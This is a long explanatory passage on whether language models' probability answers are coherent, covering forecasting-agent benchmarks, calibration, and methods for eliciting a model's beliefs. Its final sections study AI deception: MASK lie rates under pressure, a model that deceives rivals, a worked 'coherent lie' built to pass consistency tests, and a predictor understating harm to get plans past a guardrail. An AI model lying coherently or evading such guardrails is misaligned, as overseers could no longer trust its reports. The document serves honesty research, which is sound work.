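The models rarely failed when an item stated every probability and involved a single hidden factor, as in the textile plant example. They did worse on items that used phrases like "almost always correct", and worst when these also involved a chain of claims. In one such item, the claim is that an invented company has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about the Cold War. The whole claim is true only if all three parts are. On chained items with verbal phrases, the mean residual reached 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Compared with each model's answers about the parts, Haiku's direct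 answers to chained claims were often too high, which resembles the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini's were often too low.

Simple checks found almost no inconsistency. The probabilities that a model gave to the states of a hidden factor typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though each came from a separate call. Filbry and colleagues had found many cases where the probabilities of an event and its complement, given in separate chats, did not sum to 1, but they asked about real future events. Potash's models could work out an answer from the record, so his test measures how consistently models reason from shared evidence more than whether their existing opinions about the world agree.

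He also tested a causal version of the law. One item describes 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, which last longer anyway. Of the batteries charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. If all 500 had been charged slowly, the figure would be 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781, or 52.6%, where the weights are each line's share of the batteries. Models almost always got this right. On another battery item, DeepSeek and GLM each gave one answer that exactly matched the observed rate, although their separate answers about the two lines implied the correct answer.

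### More reasoning does not remove the contradictions

Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, the most coherent models, wrote about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer (a token is a word or part of one). Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote between 4,400 and 7,200, and DeepSeek wrote 16,900.

Models from different companies differ in many other ways, and hard questions can both lengthen the reasoning and increase the residual. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each item within each model. The correlation between residual size and reasoning length ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across models, and none was clearly different from zero. Because this comparison relies on natural variation in length, it cannot show what would happen if a user told the model to reason much longer.

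Shah and colleagues did change that setting, in a test with population counts instead of probabilities. The US census divides each county into tracts and most tracts into several block groups, so the estimates for a tract's block groups should add up to the estimate for the tract. They asked about each area in a separate call. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6.1 Sol from low to medium to high, the typical difference between runs in its tract estimates fell from 12.0% to 10.0% to 8.5%. But the typical gap between the tract estimate and the sum of its block-group estimates rose from 12.0% to 12.6% to 13.4%, so more reasoning reduced the noise but not the contradiction.

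To test whether noise alone could explain these gaps, the researchers simulated a coherent model. They adjusted the averaged estimates until they added up exactly, restored the variation between runs, and measured the resulting gaps. For GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, noise alone produced a typical gap of about 5%, and none of 1,000 simulations reached the observed 12.0%. Unlike Potash's method, this one needs only repeated answers to the same prompt, but it cannot show whether a gap would remain if the prompt were reworded.

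### Do large residuals indicate wrong answers?

Potash's items have known correct answers, so he could compare each residual with the error in the direct answer. Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations ranging from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for residuals above 0.5 as for residuals of 0.1 or less, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four.

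Part of this correlation is mechanical. If the direct answer and the implied answer are 0.6 apart in log-odds, they cannot both be within 0.29 of the truth. In symbols, where D is the implied answer,

|r| ≤ error of the direct answer + error of D

In the textile plant example, the direct answer of 0.36 is too high by 0.239 in log-odds, and the implied answer of 0.316 is too high by 0.042. Because both are too high, the residual is the difference between these errors, 0.197. Raising the direct answer further would increase both its error and the residual.

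This effect can be large. If the errors in the direct and implied answers were independent and followed the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct error would be about 0.37, even if the model found every item equally hard. Haiku's 0.40 is barely higher. The two errors may share a cause, such as a misreading of the record, which would move both answers together and weaken the effect. Differences in difficulty between items would strengthen the correlation, since a hard item can make both answers less accurate.

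A large residual is still a useful warning, but whether the direct or the implied answer is more often closer to the truth depends on the model. When the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all residuals, the implied answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with implied ones would not generally improve them.

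### The same law for populations and categories

The hidden factor can also be the group a person belongs to. Suppose 60% of a city's residents own their homes and 40% rent. If a model estimates that 50% of owners and 30% of renters support a new tax, it should estimate 42% for the whole city. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting a population in two, then splitting each part again, and so on. They asked models about the groups at each level and combined the answers into estimates for the whole population. These estimates often disagreed, even for frontier models.

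The combined estimates were often closer to data from real people than the direct ones were, especially when they came from smaller groups. The researchers call this the *macro fallacy* and suggest that models contain relevant information about the groups but do not reliably use it when asked about everyone.

Shah and colleagues found the same with census areas. They attribute it to a model moving its estimate towards a typical size for that kind of area when it is unsure. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the sum is too low for tracts with few block groups and too high for tracts with many. The label alone can change the answer. In 60 tracts with only one block group, the tract and the block group are the same piece of land, yet the models' estimates were typically 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called it a block group.

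Adding up the estimates for a tract's block groups still gave a better estimate of its population than asking for the total directly. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were typically off by a factor of 1.20, and averaging 12 of them hardly changed this. Adding up the block groups reduced the error to a factor of 1.14. Asking about the block groups can bring in information that repeating the same question does not.

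Asking for the tract and its block groups in one prompt made the numbers add up almost perfectly, but the block-group estimates became less accurate for four of the five models tested this way in the first part of the study. The models chose a total and divided it, often by land area. This supports the simpler explanation for why GPT-OSS-120B was coherent when it saw all of Andrews and Sarkar's questions together.

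Breaking a question into parts can also make answers much worse. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested Jev and Laya, a small open model that also returns probabilities for a list of options. One task was to sort customer requests into 150 types, grouped into ten categories. Joy asked each model for the type directly, then calculated each type's probability by multiplying the probability of its category by the probability of the type within that category. The second method lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

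Noise cannot explain the disagreement between Jev's direct answers about the categories and the totals for the types within them. Making the two match would require moving an average of 35% of the probability from one category to another, while Jev's answers to identical requests for the type differed by only about 2%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the category names instead. When asked directly for the type of the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct answer, paying a bill, a probability of 1.00. When asked for the category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" zero. The dataset files bill payments under banking, so the calculated probability of the correct type was also zero. The cause may be the everyday meaning of "utility", a company that supplies electricity. Repeating the question would not reveal this problem, and neither would Potash's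 three wordings, which change the start of the question but keep the option names.

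## Consistency, accuracy and calibration in forecasting agents

A set of forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still make no sense. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that forecasts an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The forecasts are coherent because the chance for Austria is lower than the chance for the whole group, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. But together they imply an absurd 87.5% chance (7/8) that Russia invades Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine.

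FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, used combinations like this one to measure consistency. It then tested whether the most consistent agents were also the most accurate.

### Nine agents and 1,430 questions

An agent in this study is a language model with software that lets it search the web and read pages before answering. FutureSearch compared nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, with some agents sharing a model. All nine answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions from BTF-3, a benchmark of questions with known outcomes. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the agents cannot look up the answers because they search a frozen copy of the web that returns nothing from after the forecast date. Each forecast takes several minutes and costs about a dollar.

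Even this many questions were not enough to rank all nine agents. Of the 36 pairs of agents, only 22 had clearly different Brier scores, and the agents in second to fifth place scored within 0.004 of one another. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions, so each further improvement is harder to confirm. The method does not work for ten-year forecasts, because any ten-year question that has already resolved covers a decade that current models learned about in training.

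### How the consistency score works

FutureSearch reports that frontier agents rarely break simple rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. It therefore has a language model review each agent's forecasts for combinations that are implausible together and revise them. The model reviews the questions in order of forecast date and never uses later ones. An agent's score is the total change in its probabilities, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions. A lower score means the agent is more consistent.

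In the Russian example, a sensible repair would raise the first forecast a little, say from 8% to 9%, and lower the second a lot, say from 7% to 1%. That is a total change of 7 points, or 3.5 points per question. If Russia invades neither Austria nor any other such country, the repair lowers the average Brier score of the two forecasts from about 0.0057 to 0.0041.

The review replaces a rule of logic with a model's judgment of what is plausible. A tester could keep the rule by also asking the agent how likely Russia would be to invade Austria if it invaded a European country other than Ukraine. If the agent answered 2%, its answers would imply a probability of 0.08 × 0.02, or 0.16%, for Austria. That is far below the 7% it gave directly, so its forecasts would fail the ordinary conditional check. The review saves the tester from writing such a question for every combination, but it makes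 the score depend on the reviewing model, and another model might revise different forecasts. In eight revisions, the reviewer also recorded a different number from the one it reached in its reasoning, usually just that number's first digit, and FutureSearch corrected these errors.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question and was the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Earlier tests based on logical rules also found positive correlations. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, four more than the Brier score did.

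With only nine agents, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. Separating more pairs of agents also doesn't make consistency a better guide to accuracy. For example, the average length of an agent's answers might separate all 36 pairs without indicating which agent forecasts best.

The correlation could also have a different cause. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, it will change the forecasts of other good forecasters least because it agrees with them. The score would then predict accuracy even if consistency were unrelated to accuracy. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model revise each forecast without seeing the related questions, and comparing the results.

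Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026 and the questions date from late April and May, so it may have ranked first because it had already seen some of the outcomes. A model that had seen them would look both accurate and consistent. Andrews and Sarkar note that their own measure would be zero for a model that had memorised the outcomes. FutureSearch (2026) reports on its leaderboard page that Opus 5 got none right when asked about five events from May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Opus 5 also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models, whereas a model that knew the outcomes should have made more. Leakage therefore seems unlikely, though more recent background knowledge may have helped Opus 5 search well.

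### Gains from the repair

The revised forecasts were more accurate than the originals for all nine agents, but the gains were small. Brier scores improved by between 0.0003 (Opus 5) and 0.0031 (Sonnet 5), and only four of the gains were clearly larger than chance would produce. The least consistent agents tended to gain the most. A gain of 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place.

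FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* partly explains the low averages. Most of the benchmark's questions have no related question, so the review does not change their forecasts. The average gain on the forecasts it did change was 0.0048, roughly three times the average over all forecasts, which implies that the review changed about a third of them. If the share was similar for Sonnet 5, its score of 2.04 means that a typical revision was about 6 points.

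These gains show that the review helps, but they may not come from consistency alone, since the reviewing model may also add knowledge that the agent lacked. The earlier experiments with ArbitrageForecaster suggest that such added information matters, because forcing the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1 made forecasts worse, while taking account of a related event made them slightly better.

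FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, because the review is part of the product it sells, and it tested the review on its own benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also publishes scores for the benchmark, but takes them from FutureSearch's website, so they are not independent confirmation. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit to a benchmark it uses repeatedly, and it treats tournaments run by other organisations as the real test. It has released the benchmark's data, which should make the study easier to check.

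By default, the product draws on a user's earlier forecasts when making a new one, so its sessions are not separate instances. Anyone using it to test coherence has to turn this setting off first. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* recommends doing so when asking the same question several times, because the later answers would otherwise move towards the earlier ones.

### Why other studies still find broken rules

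FutureSearch says that frontier agents rarely break the plain rules, which seems to conflict with the frequent violations that Filbry and colleagues found. FutureSearch gives no violation rate, so a direct comparison is impossible, but differences between the two tasks could explain much of the gap.

One difference is that Filbry and colleagues wrote their questions in logically related pairs, so an agent could break a consistency rule on any pair. Most BTF-3 questions have no related question, such as one about the opposite outcome, so the benchmark will seldom reveal an agent's contradictions.

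The evidence available to each session probably also matters. FutureSearch's agents read dozens of pages from the same frozen copy of the web before answering, so two sessions on related questions are likely to find similar facts. Potash's models worked from a shared record, and their probabilities for the states of a hidden factor typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. By contrast, Li and colleagues found large errors when they switched off Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning. Those errors more than halved when the model wrote out its probabilities instead of answering yes or no.

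Researchers also set different thresholds for inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar reported how often a bettor could guarantee a profit of a tenth of a cent per dollar staked, a contradiction too small for a reader to notice. FutureSearch claims only that agents rarely fail "outright", and even that may not hold beyond its benchmark. When describing its product, the company warns that an agent answering one question at a time can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that sum to more than 100%.

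### Coherent but uninformative

A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its negation always passes the complement check, but these answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Whether the forecaster is calibrated depends on which answers the tester counts. If the tester counts the answers to both the questions and their negations, calibration is perfect, because exactly one of each pair comes true. But if the tester counts only the answers to the original questions, and 30% of those turn out "yes", the forecaster's probabilities are 20 percentage points too high.

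The same strategy can pass more elaborate tests. Li and colleagues used items with three possible labels, and they point out that a model could pass all of their checks without reading the item by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every "not this label" a probability of 2/3.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts either. On an older benchmark, BTF-2, FutureSearch splits the Brier score into calibration error and *refinement*, which measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. An agent built on Grok 4.20 Beta had the second-lowest calibration error of five agents (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher calibration error (0.005) but a better Brier score (0.130), because its refinement was almost twice as high.

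### Calibrated but incoherent

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated on two sets of questions and contradict itself. Suppose that on each of 20 days, a forecaster gives a probability to A and another to "A and B":

| Days | Probability of A | Days on which A happened | Probability of "A and B" | Days on which both happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.2 | 1, 2 | 0.1 | none |
| 6–10 | 0.2 | none | 0.5 | none |
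| 11–15 | 0.8 | all five | 0.5 | all five |
| 16–20 | 0.8 | 16, 17, 18 | 0.1 | 16 |

The forecasts for A are calibrated, since A happened on two of the ten days when the forecast was 0.2 and on eight of the ten when it was 0.8. The forecasts for "A and B" are also calibrated, since both events happened on five of the ten days when the forecast was 0.5 and on one of the ten when it was 0.1. Yet on days 6 to 10 the forecaster gives "A and B" a higher probability (0.5) than A (0.2), which breaks the conjunction rule.

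A calibration test doesn't detect this because it groups days by one forecast at a time. For A, it groups days 6 to 10 with days 1 to 5. For "A and B", it groups them with days 11 to 15, when both events happened every day, which offsets the five days when they never both did. A tester who grouped days by both forecasts together would see the problem, since "A and B" had a forecast of 0.5 on days 6 to 10 and never happened. Calibration in this stricter sense implies coherence, because each pair of forecasts would equal a pair of real frequencies, and "A and B" cannot happen more often than A.

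*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* proves that ordinary calibration requires only the average forecasts to be coherent. Here the forecasts average 0.5 for A and 0.3 for "A and B", matching the two events' frequencies over the 20 days.

Making the forecasts coherent can worsen their calibration. On days 6 to 10, the nearest coherent pair is 0.35 for both, and using it improves the average Brier score over all 40 forecasts from 0.165 to 0.159. But A now has a forecast of 0.35 on five days when it never happened, and A's remaining forecasts of 0.2 cover five days on which it happened twice. The paper warns more generally that moving answers to the nearest coherent set can increase their calibration error, even though it never worsens their total Brier score.

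### Measuring calibration without outcomes

Some contradictions prove that a model is miscalibrated, even when nobody knows the outcomes. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to every statement and 0.80 to every negation. The fractions of statements and negations that are true must sum to 1, but the forecasts sum to 1.60, so the forecasts are off by at least 0.30 on average. The test cannot show which forecasts are wrong. If 80% of the statements are true, for example, the model is perfectly calibrated on them and all the error is in the negations.

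The same paper extends this reasoning to find the smallest calibration error compatible with a set of answers, then applies it to four models that classify texts. It obtained lower limits for seven combinations of model and dataset, from 0.029 for Jev on news articles to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia entries. Each limit was between about half and nine tenths of the calibration error estimated from the correct labels. A limit of zero would not have shown that a model was well calibrated, because a coherent model can still be badly calibrated.

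Li and colleagues found a simple case of this in Jev, whose probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14. A calibrated model's probabilities would average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380, so the calibration error is detectable without knowing any correct labels. When Jev instead had to choose among the three labels in one question, its probabilities always summed to 1, so their average was exactly 1/3 and could no longer reveal the error.

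Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured both calibration and consistency, and found that the method with the lowest calibration error also exposed many contradictions. They asked two-step questions such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Answering that correctly requires knowing where Steven Spielberg was born, so a model should be at least as confident in its answer when the question names Spielberg directly. They measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by asking it to state a probability, reading off the probability it assigned to "true", and sampling 16 answers to see how often they agreed.

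The sampling method had a calibration error of 0.25, against 0.70 and 0.78 for the others, but it gave the harder question the higher confidence 31% of the time. The other methods gave almost every answer a confidence close to 0 or 1, and their rates of this error were as low as 4.9%. Near-certain answers make contradictions less likely, since a model that is always 100% confident never ranks the harder question higher. Similarly, Jev's contradictions in Li and colleagues' test were largest on the items it was least sure about.

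The 31% figure probably overstates the real incoherence, because 16 samples give only a rough measure of confidence. If a model gave its usual answer 90% of the time to both questions, the harder one would still get the higher measured confidence by chance in about 38% of cases. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation, because the inconsistency between rewordings grew when they drew more samples. But that is a different test, and it does not show how many of the violations on two-step questions would remain with more samples. They also acknowledge that the share of agreeing samples may not match the model's beliefs.

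The paper describes calibration as apparently independent of coherence, but its experimental results are mixed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 versus 0.365) but a 15% higher error on a version of the conditional check. Asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its error on the check from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed the difference between its probabilities for reworded questions.

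## Why consistent answers need not be honest

Testing a model's honesty means comparing its answers with its beliefs, but no record of those beliefs exists. Some researchers have hoped to use consistency to identify them. A person's real beliefs about a subject usually fit together, so if a method finds something inside a model that follows the rules of probability, it may have found the model's beliefs.

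### Searching a model for its beliefs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false, without giving the method any correct answers. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
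2. Run the model on both texts and record its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text.
3. Subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone does not separate them.
4. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

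If p⁺ is the probe's number for "Yes" and p⁻ its number for "No", training minimises the average of this loss:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises violations of the complement rule. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the rule by giving 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
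| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA (82.1% before, 83.8% after), as if it had found knowledge in the model that the model's answers did not reflect.

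The last two rows of the table contain a warning, though. The loss is zero whether the probe's answer is yes or no.

### Any yes-or-no feature passes

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this flaw invalidates the argument for CCS. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text, its consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it answers every question by counting letters.

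A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer, but the sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The loss stays the same if the confidence term treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does after the researchers' correction to the original formula. The same change works for any set of questions, so a probe that is right about everything has the same loss as one that is wrong about any chosen set.

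The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A simple probe can't compute every property from a model's activations, and the property it learns depends on which properties stand out there. The researchers therefore tested probes that had to sort film reviews into positive and negative using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

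In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another test, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt didn't include her answer for the text being classified, but almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer she would have given for texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The probes were harder to mislead on a model with extra training to follow instructions, where the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times. The researchers also caution that a probe may only be detecting whether two words in the prompt match, rather than representing Alice's opinion.

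On five datasets where CCS did well, its success depended more on the confidence term in its loss than on the consistency term. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) removed each term in turn. Probes trained without the consistency term still scored between 81% and 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for those trained without the confidence term. The confidence term steers the probe towards whatever varies most in the activations. That is often truth when the two texts differ mainly in whether they are true, but it may be Alice's opinion when she has one.

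Adding more rules, such as the conjunction rule, would exclude a feature like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice's opinion. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs can be coherent too, so a probe that had found an astrologer's beliefs could satisfy every rule of probability.

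### Labels that predict one another

Later methods put less weight on logic. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. "Coherence" in its name therefore means more than obeying the rules of probability. The score for a set of labels is

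α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Logic requires only that each claim and its reverse get opposite labels, which leaves four possibilities. Calling honesty and correct code the more harmless options scores well because a single idea of harmlessness explains both labels.

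The researchers used the labels to train Llama models and compared the results with training on labels from people or answer keys:

| Task | ICM | Labels from people or answer keys | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

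ICM finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The logical rules mostly kept ICM from giving every claim the same label. Removing them did little harm to the results on misconceptions but ruined those on replies.

Some of the reported success may also be fragile. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method with the original code. On the replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The group, which included one of ICM's inventors, found that much simpler methods, such as feeding the model's own guesses back to it as examples, came close to the published results. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions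 task leaked information, because it required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal that others were false.

Harder datasets caused more serious failures. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives, including one of those simpler methods in place of ICM. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points on maths problems when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Almost all of them, when used to judge whether political statements were factually correct, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than the facts. They were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about maths. These failures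 could go unnoticed, since people would use such methods where nobody has the correct labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and the failures. It proves that, when a few correct labels are available, favouring the answers that are most probable together optimises a lower bound on accuracy. The guarantee's strength depends on how closely the model supplying the probabilities matches the process that generates the correct answers. Because a language model gets its probabilities from human text, Shrivastava and colleagues warn that the methods may fail where people consistently hold a false belief.

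Even correct labels help only if they separate truth from the alternatives. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a model that tells allies the truth and deceives rivals. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish truth from the expected answer. When tested on conversations with rivals, that probe ranked true and false answers almost perfectly in reverse, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

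### A coherent lie

The same problem affects tests of a model's written answers. A coherence test compares the answers only with one another, so any probability distribution passes, including one the model does not hold. Suppose a model believes that a building project will probably finish late, but reports otherwise:

| Question | What the model believes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Will the project finish late? | 0.60 | 0.10 |
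| If it is late, will it go over budget? | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| If it is on time, will it go over budget? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Will it go over budget? | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Will it be both late and over budget? | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Both columns are coherent, and two of the five reports are honest. The test would catch a less thorough lie, in which the model reported 0.10 for "late" but left its 0.42 for "late and over budget" unchanged. False answers are harder to keep consistent when separate copies of the model answer the questions, but it is still possible if all the copies apply the same bias.

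Judging behaviour more strictly does not fully solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system reports what it believes, while another system might report whatever its evaluators would accept as true. Both give the same answers wherever the evaluators are right, so the feedback cannot favour one over the other. They differ on questions the evaluators get wrong, where an honest answer would be most useful. The theorem is about training, but a coherence test has the same limitation, since the evaluators' opinions may also be coherent and a system that reports them could pass.

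### Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

A test of honesty needs a second measurement to compare with the model's statement. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues get one by asking about the same fact in two situations. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, such as having to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. Separate neutral prompts just ask for the fact. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied. If the neutral answer is wrong but the model repeats it under pressure, the model is inaccurate but honest.

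MASK uses consistency to decide whether a model has a belief it could lie about. It asks the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, MASK records that the model has no belief and doesn't count what it says under pressure as a lie. MASK therefore requires consistent answers before it judges honesty, whereas consistency was supposed to be the evidence for truth in CCS.

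Under this rule, a model can look more honest by having fewer consistent beliefs. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 cases and has no consistent belief in another 20. Its lie rate is 40% across all cases, but 50% across the 80 where it has a consistent belief. The larger models in the study gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their cases could count as lies.

Among ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, the lie rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models may behave quite differently. The more lasting result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so measuring accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring honesty.

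MASK assumes that a model's answer to a neutral prompt is sincere. It checked this by asking GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, and the replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of clear cases. This suggests that MASK can detect lies that a prompt induces. But a model that hid something in every setting would give the same false answer under neutral prompts and under pressure, and MASK would classify that answer as an honest mistake.

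### Are coordinated lies rare?

The strongest reply to this is that a lie that survives many questions should be very unlikely to arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation LawZero, develop this argument for their proposed "Scientist AI". Its core predictor estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. They call the predictor honest if the effects of its answers do not influence what it answers, so their definition does not require a separate belief to compare the answers with. A *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate the harm from an action, including giving an answer, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

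To get a dangerous plan past the guardrail, the predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this. Training would also not favor these predictors, because it never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. They prove that, under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

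How unlikely this is depends on whether the errors can share a cause. If a predictor had to understate harm in 20 answers, and each error had an independent 5% chance, the chance of all 20 would be about 1 in 10²⁶. But if a single internal feature lowered all 20 estimates together, and such a feature had a 1% chance of developing, the chance of all 20 errors would be at least 1%. In the building project, one false number, carried through the ordinary rules of probability, was enough to produce the other false reports. The proof includes a term for the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training results. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this share to be small, but the proof does not establish that it is.

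Most current chatbots don't meet the assumption about training, because developers usually train them partly on human ratings, which reward answers for their effect on the raters. So even if the argument holds for a Scientist AI, it may offer no assurance about the models tested for coherence so far.

The data must also distinguish "someone claimed that x" from "x". Otherwise the predictor could learn to repeat what people say, as the probes learned to repeat Alice. Bengio and colleagues specify what a system for labelling the data must achieve, but leave its design to future work. They also exclude deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

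Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility result also applies to the Scientist AI. Their paper and the Scientist AI paper, which share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, do not necessarily contradict each other, because Friedl and colleagues rule out only certainty that training will produce an honest system, while the Scientist AI paper argues that safety is highly probable. Neither paper establishes how often training that fits the data would produce a system that answers as its evaluators would.

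### When developers train models to be coherent

If coordinated lies are rare, passing a coherence test is some evidence of honesty. Suppose 10% of models are dishonest, and that honest models pass a demanding test 80% of the time and dishonest ones 20%. A model that passes then has a 2.7% chance of being dishonest. Now suppose developers train all models until honest and dishonest ones both pass 95% of the time. The chance that a passing model is dishonest is again 10%, so the test no longer provides any information about honesty.

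Andrews and Sarkar's proposal to reward coherence during training could make a model's answers consistent without making them honest. Keeping some test questions secret, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, prevents a model from memorising the right responses, but it does not help if the model has learned to make any set of answers coherent.

Training for consistency could even spread a lie to more answers. The model that reports 0.10 for a late finish but answers the other four questions about the project honestly contradicts itself. An honest repair would raise 0.10 to 0.60. A dishonest one would lower "over budget" from 0.50 to 0.25 and "late and over budget" from 0.42 to 0.07. Both remove the contradiction, but the dishonest repair is the smaller change when measured by the sum of squared differences (0.185 against 0.25). A compromise between them would be smaller still and would leave three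 answers partly false.

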